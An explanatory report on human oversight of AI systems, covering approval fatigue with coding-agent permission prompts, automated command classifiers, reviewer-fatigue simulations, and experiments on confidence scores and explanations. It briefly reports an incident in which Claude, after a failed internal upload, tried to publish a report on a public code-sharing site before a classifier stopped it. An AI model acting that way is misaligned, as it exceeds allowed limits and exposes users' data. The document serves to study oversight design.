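Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to correct it. If a software agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is (12 + 3) / 3 = 5, because the other four can work while the person helps one.

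This is a best case, in which the agents need help one after another. If two of them stop in the same minute, one has to wait, and later the person may have nothing to do. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits 3 minutes on average, the fan-out in the example falls from 5 to 3.

In one experiment, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones. The estimated waiting time averaged 35 seconds for drones in a queue and 264 seconds for drones whose operator had not noticed that they needed help. Including these waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% drop occurred with the most automated version, which armed and fired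 weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) divides this time into choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots to track. People also interrupt robots that could have continued alone, so *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can manage by itself from the time a person thinks it can. If the user in the example checks each agent after 6 minutes instead of 12, the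 fan-out is again only 3.

A drone may fly into danger while it waits for a decision. A software agent that has stopped to ask permission does no harm, but it also gets no work done, so its user has a reason to answer quickly.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the user to approve most of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

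Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. In August 2026 the company announced that an automated classifier would check commands by default for most individual and team subscribers.

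A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers are careless. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, just as a perfect benefits officer would nearly always agree with the system. Comparing approval rates for commands and plans doesn't settle the matter either, because people have preferences about how to build something and may reject a plan just to request changes. But frequent approval doesn't prove trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

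Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no harmful effect. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

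| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

There are good reasons to doubt that these percentages apply to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, and nothing real was at stake, as some may have assumed. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the results to justify a change that lets the product run longer without interruption. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline within sessions, because people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. The test also measured only sensitivity, not how often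 the classifier blocks harmless commands.

Still, the experiment shows that a person can approve a dangerous command that is on the screen and that they have the power to refuse. To match the classifier, developers working on their own projects would have to be more than six times as likely as the testers to block such commands. Adding the testers' vetoes to the classifier's would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

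The initial 17% may matter more than the decline. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it can hardly explain the low starting rate. Some testers may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed the prompt was a formality. Showing fewer prompts would not fix either problem.

People did much better in a smaller experiment with a different task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry each supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

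Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Unwanted actions were also common, so participants had reason to look for them. Some were fairly harmless, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Only 12% of the participants who reviewed every action individually blocked that call, but 79% blocked a public post saying that the user was travelling. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment therefore applies to a rare technical command among many routine ones, and is not a general limit on human attention. Developers using coding agents mostly face the same situation as in Anthropic's experiment.

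### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, sending more requests could eventually let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer whose reliability depended on how many actions, *n*, the reviewer had already handled:

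- For the first *C* actions, reliability is 1.
- After that, it is 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), with a minimum of 0.2.

If a reviewer's capacity, *C*, is 25, they catch every dangerous action in their first 25 reviews. Their chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th review and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

With a high threshold, few actions go to the reviewer, and some dangerous ones run automatically. With a low threshold, the reviewer sees nearly everything but approves dangerous actions when tired. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

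Turan states that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve. No people took part, and a reviewer who tired more slowly or recovered during breaks could handle more requests. Turan also judged 83 of the 125 actions to need approval or blocking, while a real stream of commands would contain far more harmless ones. The simulation shows that more review can be worse, but not how much review is too much for real people.

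We can apply the same curve to the agency's 585 flagged claims, 90 of which are wrong. Suppose each officer has a capacity of 25 and works through every claim received, and that if there are four officers, they share the claims equally.

| Claims sent for review | Errors one officer finds | Errors four officers find |
|---|---|---|
| All 585, in random order | 23 | 40 |
| Only the 113 "likely errors" | 33 | 64 |
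| All 585, "likely errors" first | 38 | 72 |

An officer who reviews 113 claims finds more errors than one who reviews 585 in random order, but an officer who reviews all 585 with the likely errors first finds the most. Extra reviews do harm only when they come before the important ones. The agency can therefore get much of the benefit by sorting the claims, without dropping any. A developer cannot sort an agent's commands because they arrive one at a time, so it makes more sense for the agent to ask for approval less often.

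Asking people less often does not guarantee more careful answers. Another group in Yan's experiment began by setting rules for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. These participants saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. People who were asked about every action approved only 40%. The 67% leaves out actions that "never" rules blocked before a prompt could appear, but even counting those, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this does not refute Turan's model. The result suggests that people who have already set a rule may feel they have done part of the checking.

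### How developers divide their attention

Studies show how working developers manage when they cannot read everything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent run. They put most of their effort into instructions and plans beforehand and into reviewing the code afterwards.

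To shorten the review, many of the developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but a developer who relied on passing tests would have missed the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, because those defects passed the automatic checks. Corrections also create more work, because an agent asked to fix one problem may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review it again.

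Developers reviewed code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line that was part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews took place in mid-2025 and mostly concerned small tasks. Agents now work for much longer without help, so each review may cover far more code.

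Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of it, but 61% of these careful reviewers also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

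Careful code review does not make up for this, because the finished code will not show that the agent read a password or deleted a file elsewhere on the computer. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave their agents more freedom were more likely to approve actions without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems were also more likely to do this for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were more careful with four types, including destructive commands.

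These are volunteers' reports of their own habits, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable. Half the respondents said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision tasks were very or extremely demanding. A manager who measures only the coding time an agent saves will miss how demanding the supervision is.

Many users stop answering prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script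 contains, so reading the prompt for longer would not help. Incident reports cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm, since nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent continue automatically more often but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong. Intervening works only if users notice the problem in time, and in the drone experiment most of the waiting occurred because operators had not noticed.

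Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user has two roles. The user wants to finish a task but must also be ready to delay it. They recommend that employers rotate people through oversight work and that developers build in deliberate pauses at important points, but they do not test these measures. Rotation would help a reviewer like Turan's if rest restored attention, but it would do little for testers who missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

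### Tutors who read a chatbot's conversations

Benefits officers mostly review work that someone else wanted done, so a study of university tutors may be closer to their situation. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they supervised an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. At that minimum rate, they would review 480 conversations in 12 weeks, roughly a fifth of the 2,493 interactions.

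The tutors generally found their small load of five conversations a week manageable, but they described the work as boring and repetitive. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They could not see whether their comments changed anything, and for most of the term the comments had no effect. The research team used them to revise the assistant's instructions only once, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first.

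After two months, the researchers added new features to the tutors' screen. The tutors particularly liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, for example by length, and a page for sharing interesting cases with each other. They also suggested grouping similar conversations so that they could comment on a shared problem once. But if tutors use the filter to choose the most interesting conversations, they may miss errors in dull ones. The agency could give its officers some choice and still assign part of their reviews at random.

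The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as desirable in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no screen design can solve this, because someone first has to decide how the assistant should behave. The study did not count the errors that tutors caught or missed, and eight people cannot represent every kind of oversight work. But it shows that a review job can go badly even when the workload is light. An agency that hires enough officers for its 29 hours of reviews would still have to tell them what counts as an error and what happened to the errors they reported.

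### Every decision, the risky ones or the whole plan

The agency's example gives a rough idea of what it costs to review everything and what it saves to review by risk.

| What officers review | Reviews a day | Hours at three minutes each | Wrong decisions they never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 10,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Every flagged claim | 585 | 29 | 10 |
| Claims labelled "likely error" | 113 | 6 | 36 |

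Reviewing every decision gives reviewers a chance to catch every error, but very few agencies could pay for 500 hours of review a day, and the experiments give little reason to expect careful reading at that volume. Full review makes more sense for a small number of decisions with serious consequences. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite its results with the classifier.

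Reviewing by risk is common in business. A survey by the market research firm IDC, reported by Cyprus Mail, found that 70% to 74% of finance and accounting respondents either reviewed only exceptions or kept people involved in most decisions, depending on the task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares permission designs and identifies screening by risk as the only one that promises both little fatigue and high security.

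Yan's experiment tested a version of this design, which saved time but did not help people catch more unwanted actions. A language model let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven unwanted ones. Participants spent less time in total than those who reviewed every action (120 seconds compared with 142) but more on each prompt. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by the group that reviewed everything. Unlike the model in the experiment, the agency's monitor would miss some unwanted actions.

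Users can instead approve a whole plan. The agent describes what it intends to do, the user approves or changes the plan, and the agent then carries out the steps. A plan is usually shorter and easier to understand than a series of commands, and it is easy to change before the work starts. The 39% rejection rate suggests that Claude Code users at least engage with plans.

But approving a plan gives no protection against steps that are not in it. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it. The user could have read the original plan carefully and found nothing wrong, because the public site became an option only after the upload failed. Plan approval therefore needs a second check that catches departures from the plan. Some developers in Dhanorkar's interviews treated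 the plan as a record of what the agent had done and had no such check.

For the benefits agency, a rule for handling a kind of claim is the equivalent of a plan. Before the system starts processing the new payslip, an officer could compare its reading of 20 sample payslips with the originals. The system gets 10% of these claims wrong, so a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one error. At three minutes per payslip, the check would take an hour, and it could prevent 50 wrong decisions a day. Finding the same errors one claim at a time would take many more hours every day.

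If the payslip is already in use, the agency can group the flagged claims by document type, much as the tutors wanted to group conversations. An officer is more likely to recognise a common cause when 40 similar errors appear together than when they are scattered among hundreds of unrelated claims. Officers still need to individually review claims that are wrong for other reasons, such as a missing child or an old address, because correcting how the system reads the payslip will not fix those.

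## Do confidence scores and explanations help people judge when to trust an output?

An officer who opens a claim still has to judge whether the system decided it correctly. Many systems provide two further cues. A confidence score is an estimate, such as 90%, of how likely the output is to be right. An explanation gives reasons for the output, for example by highlighting the words or figures that influenced it most.

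In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every one, which they found frustrating and ineffective. Afterwards they asked for more insight into what the system was good at and how it reached its decisions. Researchers have run experiments since at least 2018 on whether such insight actually helps people catch more errors.

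### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with the output. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own ability. For example, a claims officer who distrusts the system may still sign its refusals because 40 more claims are waiting.

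Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's abilities, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

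Lee and See add two properties that make calibration more demanding. *Resolution* is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. An officer who trusts the system equally when it is 99% accurate and when it is 90% accurate has poor resolution. *Functional specificity* is how much trust depends on the particular function. For example, an officer might trust the system to add up a household's income but not to read the new payslip. A supervisor who reviews single decisions needs trust that rises and falls with the system's reliability in each case. This is the sense of "calibrated trust" used in most of the experiments below.

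Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to find out how they use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' answers to a trust questionnaire explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with a language model's advice. Participants who trusted the model less used the underlying evidence more, and one of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

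### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Counting how often people agree with right advice and disagree with wrong advice has a flaw. Someone who agrees with the system may have ignored it and reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their decision. They count only the cases in which the advice could correct a mistake or cause one:

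- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person refused the advice.

Suppose a benefits officer decides a batch of claims, then sees the system's proposals and can revise the decisions. In 50 of the claims, the officer was wrong and the system was right, and the officer switches to the system's answer in 40 of them. In another 20, the officer was right and the system was wrong, and the officer keeps the original decision in 6.

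| | Switches to right advice | Refuses wrong advice | Correct final decisions, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | 40 of 50 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 46 |
| Someone who accepts all advice | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 50 |
| Someone who refuses all advice | 0 of 50 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 |

Accepting all the advice produces the most correct decisions in these cases, because the advice is usually right. An agency that looked only at final accuracy would rate a supervisor who accepted everything as its best, although that person would never stop an error.

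Judging how well someone distinguishes right advice from wrong requires both measures. The officer switched in 80% of cases when the advice was right, but also in 70% when it was wrong, so the officer's scores are 80% and 30%, which add up to 110%. Someone who accepted three-quarters of the advice at random would score about 75% and 25%, which add up to 100%. The officer is therefore only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. Being more willing to switch raises the first measure and lowers the second, just as lowering an alert threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

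The measures leave out cases where the person and the system make the same mistake. They also require the person to decide first without the system's help. This takes as long as working without the system, so an agency would probably collect the measures only for a sample of claims.

Schemmer and colleagues ran an experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. All of the participants received the AI's verdict, and half also saw which words had influenced it. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

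| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Refused wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The increase in switching to right advice was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the small drop in refusals of wrong advice could be chance. Without explanations, participants accepted 29.6% of right advice and 28.1% of wrong advice, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% of wrong advice refused as a sign that people could recognise it, but these participants seldom changed their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. With highlighted words, the gap between the two acceptance rates grew to about 8 percentage points. This is some evidence that the explanations helped, though participants'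 final accuracy was still not significantly better than their accuracy without the AI.

### Scores that are calibrated and still useless

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often outputs with that score are correct. For example, about 90% of the claims with a score of 90% should be correct. The raw scores of many machine-learning systems are not calibrated, but developers can often correct them by rescaling them to match outcomes on past cases.

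A calibrated score is not always useful. Suppose the benefits system gives every decision a score of 99% and is right 99% of the time. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but the 100 wrong decisions have the same score as the 9,900 right ones. The table compares this system with two others that are just as accurate and well calibrated.

| Scores | Wrong decisions at each score | Errors an officer finds in the 200 lowest-scored claims |
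|---|---|---|
| 99% for every claim | 100 of 10,000 | about 2 |
| 90% for claims with the new payslip, 99.5% for the rest | 50 of 500 and 50 of 9,500 | about 20 |
| 60% for 200 claims, 99.8% for the rest | 80 of 200 and 20 of 9,800 | 80 |

(This assumes that the officer recognises every error and picks at random among claims with equal scores.)

The systems differ in how well their scores separate wrong decisions from right ones. At three minutes per claim, an officer could find 80 errors in 10 hours of reviewing with the third system, but only about two with the first. Without other evidence, the officer's judgment of which decisions to trust can be no more precise than the scores.

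A badly calibrated score can still put claims in a useful order. If the third system scored its 200 doubtful claims at 80% instead of 60%, an officer would trust each one too much, but those claims would still be at the bottom of the list. The order is enough for sorting claims, as it is for graded alarms that label an error "possible" or "likely". But the officer needs an accurate score to decide whether checking a single claim is worth ten minutes.

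Like accuracy, calibration can be good overall but poor for a particular group of cases. For example, the first system's 99% is far too high for claims with the new payslip.

### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether a well-calibrated score helps people. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first made a prediction from eight facts, such as age and occupation, and then chose between that prediction and the model's. Some participants also saw the model's confidence, given as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The researchers drew cases equally from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so that participants saw many uncertain ones.

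The confidence scores helped participants calibrate their trust in the model. Participants who saw them switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and possibly less often when it was below 60%. Participants without scores switched about equally often whatever the model's confidence. But the scores made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final predictions.

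Zhang and colleagues give a convincing reason. When the model was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so there was little room for improvement. The cases the model was unsure about were hard for people too. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and the model was more accurate in every confidence band. When the score was low, participants therefore fell back on their own judgment, which was no better than the model's.

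A low confidence score helps most when the supervisor has some other way to settle the case. If the system is unsure because a payslip scan is blurred, the officer can ask for a new copy. If it is unsure because two income records conflict, an officer with the same two records may do no better than the system. The experiment was designed to give some participants an advantage by showing them the person's marital status, which the model lacked, but this did not noticeably raise accuracy. With only nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

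### Explanations of right and wrong recommendations

Zhang and colleagues also showed nine other people a chart of how much each fact contributed to the model's prediction. The chart did not help them tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones, but nine people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test, with 1,626 participants. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that the two might correct each other's mistakes. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw an explanation,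 they were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when a researcher wrote or selected them by hand.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the logic task, a researcher had written a short supporting argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones. Participants who read a sensible argument for a wrong answer were more likely to choose that answer. On book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes anyway and learned to rely on the AI less.

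Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people the case for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts a recommendation still has to find the right answer.

These results help explain why earlier studies were more favourable to explanations. In nearly all of the studies Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, while the AI did so 87% of the time. Under those conditions, anything that makes people accept more advice raises their accuracy, even if they can't tell good advice from bad.

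*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of showing people how a whole model works, rather than explaining one output. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

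People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what it would predict, but they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. People who saw either formula were also worse at correcting a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to spot the problem, yet they moved less far from its prediction than people who could not see it.

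In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note that the apartment had an unusual combination of features. With the note, the difference between those who saw the formula and those who did not essentially disappeared. This supports the researchers' view that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the benefits agency, a short note that a payslip has an unfamiliar layout may therefore be more useful than a full account of how the system calculates income.

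Most participants in these experiments were online workers on unfamiliar tasks, but professionals can be misled too. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for France's data-protection regulator, describes an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Some received a recommendation from a machine-learning system with a brief justification. When the recommendation contradicted a panel of experts, these clinicians chose worse than those who had no recommendation. Because every recommendation came with a justification, the experiment could not separate the effect of the justification from automation bias. Clinicians who knew such systems better were less likely to follow both right and wrong recommendations.

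### Making people think before they see the advice

If people accept an explanation without examining it, a designer can try to make them think first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each photographed meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The analysis covered 199 people.

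Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
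| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, though people with no AI still did much better. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two. Adding a message with the AI's confidence to an immediate suggestion whenever the AI was uncertain also made no significant difference.

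The forcing designs barely improved performance over all questions. An improvement of 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong would by itself raise the overall score by nearly 5 points, but the score rose by only one. The averages imply that people did about 5 points worse on the questions where the AI was right. The designs seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI in general, not only when it was wrong. This may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

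Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an agency that chose a screen based on officers' preferences might well pick the wrong one.

The third apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provides a little more evidence for deciding first. Participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who later saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw the formula in the first two experiments. This comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment because it is between different people in separate experiments. Deciding first is also not enough by itself, since everyone in the hotel-review experiment did so and still gave up a correct answer for wrong advice about 30% of the time.

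### People with AI compared with AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October 2026 they published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies. Both report results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so a value of 0.5 means an improvement of half a standard deviation.

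| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | mostly traditional | generative |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

(The last figure for 2026 comes from 171 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.)

People clearly do better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two would alone. In the 2024 analysis, working together improved on the better of the two when that was the person, but did worse when it was the AI.

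The benefits agency could suffer such a loss if its officers reviewed all 10,000 decisions and corrected 60 of the 100 wrong ones, but also overturned 2% of the 9,900 right ones. They would remove 60 errors and add 198, leaving the agency with 238 wrong decisions that day instead of 100. When a system is right 99% of the time, even a small tendency to reject good outputs can cancel the benefit of catching most of the bad ones.

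*AutoAnalysis* also reports that people gained more from an AI that explained itself (p = 0.002), which seems to contradict the experiments on explanations. But this result comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues report the advantage only when comparing people with AI to people alone. People also gained much more when the AI was better at the task than they were, so explanations could produce this result just by leading people to accept more of the AI's advice.

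Human-AI teams had better results, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two did better alone, in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is also only a correlation, but it fits the case of the Allegheny County hotline, where staff listened to the caller and the risk tool had no access to the call.

The pooled figures are averages over very different tasks, including creative work that has little to do with supervision. AI agents found the papers for the 2026 update and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 sampled papers at each stage. The main result is more credible because it agrees with the 2024 analysis.

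### Explanations written by language models

The classic experiments, from 2018 to 2021, mostly used highlighted words, bar charts or short texts prepared by researchers as explanations. Language models can now write a fluent justification for any answer. More recent experiments still have not found that explanations make people good at judging advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude that people often fail to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and that explanations have rarely helped as expected.

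*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested plain-language explanations for an AI that draws on several kinds of data. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw separate advice from each kind of data. But participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations increased agreement with the AI by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong. Since the advice was presumably right more often than wrong, agreeing with it more often would raise appropriate reliance even if participants got no better at judging when to trust it.

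*Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, because that user is more likely to reject good advice. This makes sense if explanations mostly persuade. The dashboard would have to estimate each user's trust, and behaviour is a better guide to that than a questionnaire.

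Users can also ask a language model how sure it is. Its answer, such as "95% certain", is also generated text and needs the same tests as any other confidence score. The agency could collect the claims for which the model wrote 95% and count how many were right. It should also check how much the number varies. If the model writes 95% for nearly every claim, officers will learn as little from it as from the system that always gives 99%.

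Even an accurate score may not have the intended effect. In the Nottingham mammography experiment, some readers seem to have taken a low score beside a marked area to mean the area was harmless, though the designers presumably wanted them to look at it.

### When an explanation makes an error easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that these mixed results arise because an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. For example, highlighted words show what influenced a verdict on a review, but the reader still has to read the whole review to check the verdict. An explanation that points to a checkable fact can save most of that work.

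Suppose the benefits system proposes a refusal because a claimant earned £1,900 last month. A chart showing that income contributed 70% to the decision doesn't reduce what the officer has to check, but a picture of the payslip with the relevant line marked lets the officer simply compare two numbers. If this cuts the check from three minutes to 30 seconds, an officer with 5.6 hours a day for reviewing could check 672 claims instead of 112, enough to cover all 585 flagged claims.

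The account fits several of the results above. Bansal's highlighted words did not make checking much easier or improve accuracy. In the apartment experiments, a complete formula took effort to apply, whereas anyone could confirm at a glance the note that an apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom. But that note was a warning about the case, not an explanation of the prediction.

Explanations may help even when they don't make an answer easy to verify. Highlighted words helped people accept correct advice about hotel reviews, although the highlights didn't prove whether a review was fake. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that people can also learn from an explanation. In their example, a child who mistakes a very small dog for a rat may learn from the dog's highlighted face that dogs can be that small. If people do learn this way, explanations can help those who know less than the system.

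The meal experiment is harder to explain with this account, because even an easy check is of little use if people have no reason to carry it out. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and when the AI was wrong, it had missed the one with the most carbohydrates. Participants could have found the mistake by comparing a short list with a photograph, yet only 8% of their answers were right in these cases. The share rose to 27% with the forcing designs, which gave people the same list but made them think, wait or ask first.

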